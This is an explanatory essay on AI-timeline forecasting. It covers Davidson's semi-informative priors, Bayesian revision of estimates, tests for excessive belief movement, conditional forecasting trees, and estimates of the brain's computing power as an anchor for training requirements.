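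Under this rule, the hazard rate falls with each year of failure, from 1/300 in 1957 to 1/370 in 2027. Each year of failure also lengthens the median wait by a year, so the median arrival year moves two years later, rather than one as it would with a constant hazard rate like Alice's.

The more confident a forecaster was in the initial estimate, the less a failure should lower it. Davidson represents this confidence by a number of *virtual successes*, *v*, as if the forecaster had already seen *v* successes in *mv* attempts. If the first-trial probability is 1/*m*, the next year's chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*m* + *n*/*v*). The simpler rule is the case where *v* is 1. For a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred years of failure, a *v* of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 1/1,100, which seems too large a drop because that many failures was never very surprising. A *v* of 10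 lowers it only to 1/110. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Choosing the comparable cases

The first-trial probability matters much more, and it has to come from other technologies. Davidson uses four groups of comparable cases, or *reference classes*.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Weight given to it |
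|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

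The first class includes some fast successes. In 1927, nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins were related. Davidson lists eleven achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, which alone would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. But people remember the fields that succeeded more than those that failed, and the cautious estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for this.

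The second class of estimates again uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If a given amount of technological progress always carries the same chance of another such change, a modern year counts for far more than an ancient one. Under this assumption, Davidson's shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* puts the chance of a transformative technology in 1957 at between 1/130 and 1/40. At those rates, the chance over twenty years is 14–40%, compared with 0.4% when the same two events are used but every year since the Stone Age counts equally. The 14–40% range is only an upper limit for AGI, since some other technology might bring the next transformation.

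The third class works as a check on the method. If we assign AGI a probability because a scientific field is pursuing it, we should do the same for other ambitious goals, and together these probabilities shouldn't imply more revolutions than anyone expects. If ten technologies each have a 5% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, the expected number of revolutions is 0.5, which seems plausible, but probabilities several times higher would seem to imply too many.

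Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but calls all four arguments weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would lower the estimate a lot.

### When the count begins

1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, is the natural starting date, but people have defended others. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach until computers were powerful enough could start in about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy processing power comparable to one estimate of the brain's. Someone who thinks people have always tried to automate their work could start in 5000 BC.

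Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the probability to almost nothing, but it would also treat a year in the Bronze Age as equal to 2020. Davidson therefore weights the early years by how fast technology was advancing, with the growth of French income per person as a stand-in. The seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to only 139 trials. Applying the rule at the end of 2026 gives these twenty-year probabilities:

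| First-trial probability | Count from 1956 | Count from 2000 | Count from 5000 BC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% | 43% | 9% |
| 1/50 | 14% | 21% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The starting date makes a large difference only to people who thought AGI would be easy. Decades of failure should surprise them, and a late starting date removes most of those decades. Someone who began with a probability of 1/1,000 wasn't expecting success by now.

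### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines trials by research effort. Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work researchers have done on AI, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The percentage comes from a standard economic model of research. In this model, the level of technology *A* grows at a rate δ*LA*^φ, where *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is below 1, as the data on research suggest, *A* is proportional to a fixed power of all the research done so far, so a 1% increase in total research always produces the same percentage increase in technology. Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase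 in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, which suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs ten times as much research or ten thousand times as much.

The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so Davidson counts growth at that rate as one trial a year. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year, or about 2.5 trials a year. If that rate held from 1956 and continues until 2046, the field has had 175 failed trials and will have another 50 trials in the next twenty years. The probability of human-level AI in those twenty years is then 50/(300 + 175 + 50 − 1), or about 10%, about twice the estimate from counting each calendar year as one trial.

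Fast growth in inputs raises the estimate because it means more attempts in the same period, but it also means more past failures. If growth is steady from 1956, the twenty-year probability can't exceed 20/90, or 22%, however fast the growth is. A forecaster can only get a higher figure by assuming a later starting date or faster future growth in inputs than in the past.

Computing power is an input of that kind. Davidson measures it by the largest amount anyone has used to train a single AI system. An OpenAI study of image recognition found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 44 in seven years. Research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computing power. One trial is then an increase of about 23% in computing power (1.043⁵). By this count, the field had made about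 190 trials before OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, or three a year. If spending on the largest training run reached $100 billion by 2036 and computing became a hundred times cheaper, there would be more than four trials a year, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be about 13%. With spending of only $100 million, it would be 7%.

The lower spending assumption soon proved too low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Suppose, as a round figure, that the largest training run of 2026 used a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3. That adds 33 failed trials. If computing power then grows another thousandfold by 2046, the twenty-year probability is 6%, and if it grows a millionfold, 11%. The growth since 2020 slightly lowers the estimate because the method counts only whether a system was AGI, even though that growth helped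 turn a system that mostly continued pieces of text into agents that can sometimes complete twelve-hour tasks.

### The estimate for 2036

These were Davidson's estimates for AGI by the end of 2036, made from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A fixed percentage more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A fixed percentage more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
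| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central figure for computing power is so high partly because he gives half the weight to a late starting date, based on estimates of the brain's computing power. For the combined central estimate, he starts with 30% of the weight on each way of counting and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduces the weight on any version that made AGI by 2020 look likely. For example, if someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, 64 years without AGI reduce the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%. The combined estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5–35%.

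The model has so many inputs that it is easy to lose track of which ones most affect the answer. Robin Hanson, one of the reviewers, opened *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers in which readers have to search for them. Epoch AI, a research group, later diagrammed the main assumptions in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). The first-trial probability affects the answer most, and Davidson chose it, like the weights, largely by judgement.

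He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then. The estimate falls partly because eleven years remained instead of sixteen, so 4.6% is not a twenty-year probability.

### Disputes over the method

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the summary, *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson accepts that the method applies to other technologies, but not that the inputs would be the same. Alchemists tried to make gold for centuries, but for most of that time nobody knew whether it was possible, and almost nobody is trying now. AGI has a large and growing research field, and human brains show that general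 intelligence can exist. These differences answer the extreme cases fairly well, but they don't show whether AGI belongs with the goals that took fifty years or with those that took five hundred, and the four reference classes leave a tenfold range on that question.

Another objection is that research doesn't consist of independent attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested a version of the model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order, and set its inputs so that it gave the same chance of AGI within a century as the original model. The two models' yearly chances differed greatly at first, but after about fifty years they were within a factor of two of each other.

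They agree only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and there might be just one. If three independent problems were known to be unsolved in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance of solving all three would be 0.8%. So the reply works for someone who has no idea how far AI has come, but few people are in that position.

The most serious weakness of this approach, which Davidson concedes, is that it ignores the state of AI. The person in isolation has heard nothing about language models, so they would give the same probability whether AI had reached the level of GPT-6 or had never got beyond chess. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes them too low.

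### What the method is still good for

Davidson says that a prior of this kind is of little use when direct evidence is strong, as when Apple has already announced an iPhone's release date. Nobody has such a date for AGI, but the direct evidence is now strong enough that forecasters should treat 5% or 10% as a prior and raise or lower it based on what people know about AI itself.

The method can also test the common argument that AGI must be very far off because people have tried and failed to build it for seventy years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance by only about a fifth. To get a twenty-year probability below 1% from the history alone, counting from 1956, a forecaster would need a first-trial probability of about 1/1,900, which in 1956 would have put the median year for AGI at around 3866. A forecaster may have good reasons for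 such a low number, but the failures since 1956 provide very little support for it.

The historical record also limits how high an estimate it can support by itself. Even Laplace's overoptimistic starting point gives only 22% for the next twenty years when the count begins in 1956 and includes one virtual success. A forecaster who says 60% must therefore be basing most of that estimate on evidence about AI itself.

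## How new evidence should change an estimate

The standard way to revise a prior such as 5% or 10% is Bayes's rule. In its odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster named Carol is undecided between two views of human-level AI. On the "near" view, current methods need only modest additions, and human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by December 2046. On the "far" view, current methods lack something fundamental, and the chance is 10%. Carol gives the near view a 40% probability and the far view 60%, so her estimate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%.

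She then picks a result that would help tell the two views apart, such as an AI agent that, by the end of 2028, learns an unfamiliar office job from experience as well as a new employee does. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far.

| | The result appears | It doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, near to far | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 |
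| Posterior odds | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Probability of "near" | 67% | 25% |
| Chance of AGI by December 2046 | 57% | 27.5% |

No amount of evidence of this kind can move Carol's estimate above 80% or below 10%, because her two views imply those probabilities. She is also assuming that the result matters only as a sign of which view is right. If such an agent would itself speed up AI research, the 80% and the 10% should rise as well.

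A result that has a probability of 0.9 whether or not AGI is near should not change the estimate, however impressive it is. It's easy to miss this if you confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives the example that 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens, which doesn't mean that 57% of senior citizens died that year. Similarly, "if AGI were near, we would see agents like these" may be true without making AGI probable, since we might see them anyway.

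### Why expected changes cancel out

Carol doesn't yet know which column of the table will apply. By her numbers, the result has a 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36% chance of appearing. The average of her two possible future estimates is therefore 0.36 × 56.7% + 0.64 × 27.5%, which is 38% again.

This holds for any numbers. If *H* is the claim that AGI arrives by 2046 and *E* is the result, then

P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*) P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*) P(not *E*)

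Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Anyone who expects, on average, to hold a higher estimate next year should raise their estimate to that level now.

Yudkowsky's example of treating opposite observations as evidence for the same conclusion comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Courts took an accused woman's fear as proof of guilt, and also took its absence as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. A sceptic about AI might make the same mistake by treating every test that AI fails as a sign that AGI is far off, and every test it passes as a sign that the test was too easy. If failing is evidence that AGI is far off, then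 passing must be evidence, perhaps weak, that it is nearer.

The rule applies only to a claim with a fixed end date. Suppose Bob's bell curve for the arrival of AGI is centred on 2046. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, he will raise his twenty-year probability from 50% to 98%. He can consistently predict that rise today, because the later estimate covers the years up to 2056 rather than 2046.

### Predictable revisions

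Even for a fixed claim, a forecaster can often predict the direction in which their estimate will next change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect their estimate to rise to 100%. The average of the possible new estimates is still 99%, because there is a 1% chance that the estimate will fall to zero.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, describes people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, although they had expected better models. He discusses the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to the probability that AGI arrives.

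Joe Carlsmith imagines somebody in 2023 who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. The estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero. But people asked about a distant GPT-6 don't really imagine meeting it. They might say 20% for the case where it is scary smart, which makes 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when they try the real thing. Before trying it, they would have agreed that, if GPT-6 proved scary smart, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expected the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. After trying it, they value the ticket at $50.

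Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these implied that if he saw such AI, he would still be about 92% confident that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

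Carlsmith explains that people can accept something intellectually while still expecting, at a gut level, that normal life will go on. He compares them to young men who sign up for a war and would agree that the trenches will be horrible, but are shocked when they get there. The remedy is to imagine the future evidence concretely and ask what you would then believe. This helps only if your later reaction would be more reliable than your current one. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict being terrified on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash in advance. Carlsmith says that deciding which reaction to trust takes judgement, but he mostly trusts his future self, who will know more.

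The averaging rule also means that the chance of an estimate ever growing *x*-fold can't exceed 1/*x*. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2046 a 5% chance can put at most a 10% chance on their estimate ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 5%. So a forecaster who says 5% but thinks a few more years of progress could easily raise their estimate to 50% should already give a higher estimate.

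### Forecasters who swing

Many medium-sized changes to an estimate can be as suspicious as one large jump, though they are harder to notice. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the right estimate was. It measures *movement* by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and it measures the uncertainty in an estimate *p* by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

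For someone who follows Bayes's rule, the expected movement in an estimate equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Let *p* be today's estimate and *q* tomorrow's. Movement is (*q* − *p*)², and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) today and *q*(1 − *q*) tomorrow. Since the average of *q* is *p*, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the average of *q*² minus *p*². No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the daily movements from now until then are expected to add up to *p*(1 − *p*).

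For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% for AGI by 2046 and swings between 40% and 60% with each major model release. Each full swing adds 0.2² = 0.04 to total movement, so the first ten-point move and the next six swings add up to 0.25, the total the forecaster should have expected over the whole twenty years. This doesn't prove a mistake, since the news might really have gone back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31.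 It would take 33 swings to pass the lower figure and 52 to pass the higher one, and the forecaster can check this before 2046.

Expecting one's estimate to swing back and forth is harder to justify. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* worked out that a Bayesian can give at most about a 0.5% chance to their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The rise has a probability of at most two-thirds and the fall back at most seven-eighths, so ten round trips have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.0046. Still, Carlsmith reports that his level of worry varies from day to day. His colleague Katja Grace suggested that people may be able to keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts dominate on different days. If so, an average over several days is probably better than a single day's estimate.

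Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters who made nearly 600,000 probability estimates about world events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved 20% more than they should have. Reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among the more active forecasters. Excess movement seems to be a lasting personal trait, so a forecaster could measure it on ordinary questions and correct for it when estimating the probability of AGI.

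The test can show that something is wrong with the updating, but not what. Overreacting to news and forgetting earlier evidence both produce too much movement, while underreacting and favouring what one already believes produce too little. Too little movement is harder to detect, because slow, steady drift is sometimes right, and so a single forecast that barely moves can't fail the test.

It also doesn't apply directly to forecasters who report only a year. Any sequence of expected dates, however erratic, could be rational for someone who sees a small chance that AI will arrive extremely late. The forecaster has to state the spread as well. Bob's standard deviation of five years means the squared changes in his expected year should add up to about 25 by the time the question is settled, and a single five-year revision already contributes 25.

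### Where revisions go wrong

Most mistakes in revising an estimate come from getting the likelihood ratio wrong, for example by counting correlated results as if they were separate. If Carol sees two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate rises from 38% to 70%. But suppose both results come from the same new model, and a model that achieves the first has a 0.9 probability of achieving the second on the near view and 0.8 on the far view. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and her estimate rises to 58%. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and its success on twelve-hour tasks are correlated in this way, since a single training effort produced both. Opinions can be correlated too. When the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters revise their estimates in the same direction, they have largely read the same news.

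The absence of an expected result is also evidence, but it is easy to miss. Unless Carol writes down a deadline for her office agent, she will probably never notice that she should have lowered her estimate to 27.5%. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Suppose that in 2020 someone with Carol's two views had thought a collapse in AI funding and progress by 2026 was 50% likely if AGI was far and 10% likely if it was near. No collapse came, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and should have raised an estimate from 38% to 48%. Davidson's method follows the same logic when it slightly lowers the estimate for every year without AGI.

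Vivid demonstrations can make people react too much. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they planned a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we ourselves live in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier and Carlsmith hadn't doubted it, so he learned almost nothing new from the picture. Familiarity can instead make people react too little. Carlsmith notes that when an AI finally does something that once sounded frightening, you are still in the same flat with the same back pain, so it seems that this can't have been the thing to worry about.

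Both reactions fit a broader pattern. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI news is mostly weak evidence, such as a slightly better benchmark score or a laboratory head's optimistic interview. Forecasters who revise their estimates after every item are likely to change them too much, and may then change them too little when decisive evidence appears.

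An estimate can also change because the question has changed. If Carol's 38% is for AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, and after an impressive release she gives 60% to "AI that can do most office work", she may not have changed her estimate for AGI. Sceptics can make the same error by raising the standard each time a machine meets it. Raising the standard is sometimes justified, however. When a computer that could do nothing else beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that chess was a poor sign of general intelligence. They were right to give similar feats less weight afterwards, although anyone who had bet that no machine would win at chess had still lost the bet.

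### When the model itself is wrong

Sometimes an event is so improbable on every view a forecaster is considering that the right response is to reject an assumption behind those views rather than move weight between them. Claire Cardie's answer to Hanson, for example, implied that language processing would reach human level in 2093 if progress continued at a constant pace. A forecaster who put a standard deviation of ten years around that date would have given today's language models about a one in 100 billion chance of existing by 2026. Their existence shows that the assumption of a constant pace was wrong, and moving the date from 2093 to 2080 would not fix it.

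A forecaster can handle this within Bayes's rule by reserving some probability for "none of the above". Suppose Carol gives 5% to the possibility that neither of her views describes AI correctly, and in that case would put AGI by 2046 at 40%. A small company then matches the leading AI models with a thousandth of their computing power, which she had thought almost impossible.

| View | Weight before | Probability of the event | Weight after |
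|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 38% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Far | 57% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Neither | 5% | 10% | 79% |

Her estimate rises only from 38% to 42%. If she had considered only the first two views, the event would have been ordinary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and her estimate would have risen to 50%. With the third view included, the event mainly makes her doubt her model, and she now has good reason to build a new one before trusting any number. An ordinary result raises that doubt much less. If her office agent appears, and she had given it a probability of 0.4 under the third view, the weight on that view rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

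The last row is the weak point. Nobody can really calculate how probable an event is under a theory nobody has thought of, so the 10% is a guess. A forecaster who guessed 0.1% would keep nearly all their confidence in the old views. Still, a reserve of zero is clearly wrong, because no evidence can raise it.

The error may also lie in the data. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so either AGI would arrive before then or progress would stall. In fact, computing power was doubling only every six to ten months. Anyone who accepted this argument and saw neither AGI nor a stall by 2025 should have doubted the trend before changing their mind about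 AGI.

Doubting the model sometimes means admitting that an earlier estimate was bad, and there is no value in staying consistent with a bad estimate. By the 1/*x* limit, Carlsmith should have given less than a 50% chance to his 5% ever doubling, but it doubled quickly. He considers whether the evidence was really that surprising, and decides that he may just have been wrong and should say "oops". He also warns against taking very small probabilities too literally. If you say there is a one in 10⁵⁰ chance that the next president will be a potato, and a moment later say one in 10⁴⁰, your estimate has technically grown by a factor of ten billion, but the change only shows that people can't tell such numbers apart.

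### Writing revisions down in advance

It's hard to judge a likelihood ratio fairly once you know what happened. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment because afterwards people hear only the part of the argument that covers the actual result. A forecaster can do the same with a *conditional forecast*, an estimate that applies only if some other event happens. Carol would write down three numbers today: a 36% chance that her office agent appears by the end of 2028, a 57% chance of AGI by 2046 if it does, and a 27.5% chance if it doesn't.

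Writing these estimates down also exposes contradictions. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance overall, the agent a 50% chance of appearing, and AGI a 40% chance if the agent appears. Those estimates are inconsistent, because the last two imply at least a 20% chance of AGI.

The harder problem is choosing which events to ask about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for this between 2022 and 2023, described in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that person's estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The answers form a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event splits into yes and no branches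 and every path ends in a revised probability. Because the estimates were about extinction, the results don't directly show which events matter for the arrival of AGI.

The interviews produced 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's estimate. A question scores low if it is about an event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that would change it little. They express the score as a percentage of the forecaster's total uncertainty, so a question whose answer would settle the matter completely scores 100%. The question about Carol's office agent would score about 6%.

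| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, housing or work, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
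| No AGI that meets tests of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test, the subject of a public bet | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The last two questions came from popular forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the superforecasters found the ones from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the most popular ones from the websites. A question about language models playing chess scored roughly zero. Capability tests can still be useful for forecasting AGI, because they bear much more directly on that question.

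The two groups also disagreed about what would be informative. The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, mostly wanted to see concrete harm. The experts, who put it at 17%, learned more from questions about whether anyone could align advanced AI. Only eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question, so one unusual answer could decide a ranking, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The finding that questions drawn from interviews were more informative than popular ones is better supported, though it also rests on a small group of people.

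The method takes a lot of work, which is probably why few forecasters use it. Part of that work may now be easy to automate. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI research agents that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and settled them several months later. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another shortcut, which is to borrow the structure of someone else's tree and fill in your own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than starting from nothing.

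Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the answers to four of the institute's most informative questions, and the chance of extinction given each answer. The first of the institute's questions come due in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether the forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

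## The brain's computing power as a yardstick

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so some forecasters use it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. They argue that a powerful enough computer could do any intellectual work a brain can. They use neuroscience to estimate roughly how powerful it would have to be, and the falling price of computing to predict when people will be able to afford it. They then assume that somebody will produce the software soon afterwards.

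Most AI researchers accept that a computer could in principle match the brain, and computing has become cheaper fairly predictably. The assumption about software is much weaker, because a computer as fast as a brain would still need a program that thinks. Most later work on this argument tries to estimate the resources needed to find that program.

### Retinas and connections

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. From his experience with robot vision, he judged that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplied the retina figure by 10,000, a compromise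 between those ratios, and got 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010.

In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator was already more than three times as fast as the brain was estimated to be, but nobody had a program that could give it human-level intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019 and AI to reach human level by 2029. Elhefnawy (2022) mentions a suggestion by the physicist Jack Tuszynski and colleagues that the brain also computes at the quantum level inside its neurons, which would raise the figure to about 10²⁸. Elhefnawy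 says there is no empirical evidence for this.

### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four estimation methods.

| Method | What it estimates | What Carlsmith concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough |
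| Functional | The computing that artificial systems need to do the work of the retina or visual cortex, scaled up to the whole brain | Weak evidence that this range isn't much too low |
| Limit | The most that the brain could compute with the energy it uses | More than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be necessary |
| Communication | How much information the parts of the brain can send each other | Possibly useful, but he hadn't checked the estimates |

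The middle of the mechanistic range, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assumes that a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce each signal passed on by a synapse, the connection between two neurons. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once a second. Neurons may do something more complicated, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would need over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse for neurons to account for most of the total.

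The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He was estimating a sufficient amount rather than the minimum, which is harder to establish, and a better design might need much less. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

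By Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³. Moravec had expected this to take ten years longer, while Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 2,000 times as much by 2019. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Computers as fast as a brain evidently already existed, so AI lacked something besides speed.

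Part of the problem is memory. One researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step. Running costs also matter, and the sceptics Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer later based an argument on the hourly cost of a machine that does human work. The largest omission is training. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train.

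### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training in a 2020 draft report on what she called *biological anchors*. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her model estimates when a company could afford the computing power to train a single AI model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

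Cotra started with the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model. Such a model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power because it wouldn't have to do everything a person can. But she also allowed a factor of about a hundred in the other direction because human designs tend to be worse than nature's, as cameras are worse than eyes.

She then estimated how much data such a model would need. Larger networks need more training examples because they have more adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, to set. Her central estimate was about 22 trillion examples. The computation needed for training also depends on how long each example takes, which she called the *effective horizon length*. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second. A model that plays StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets feedback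 on whether it won. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which may take years.

If an example lasts 32 seconds, training takes about

10¹⁶ × 2.2 × 10¹³ × 32 ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra used ranges, and her median for short horizons was somewhat higher, at 10³² FLOP. If a training example lasts a day or a year, the requirement is thousands or millions of times larger. She called the horizon length the second most important number in the model, after the brain's FLOP/s.

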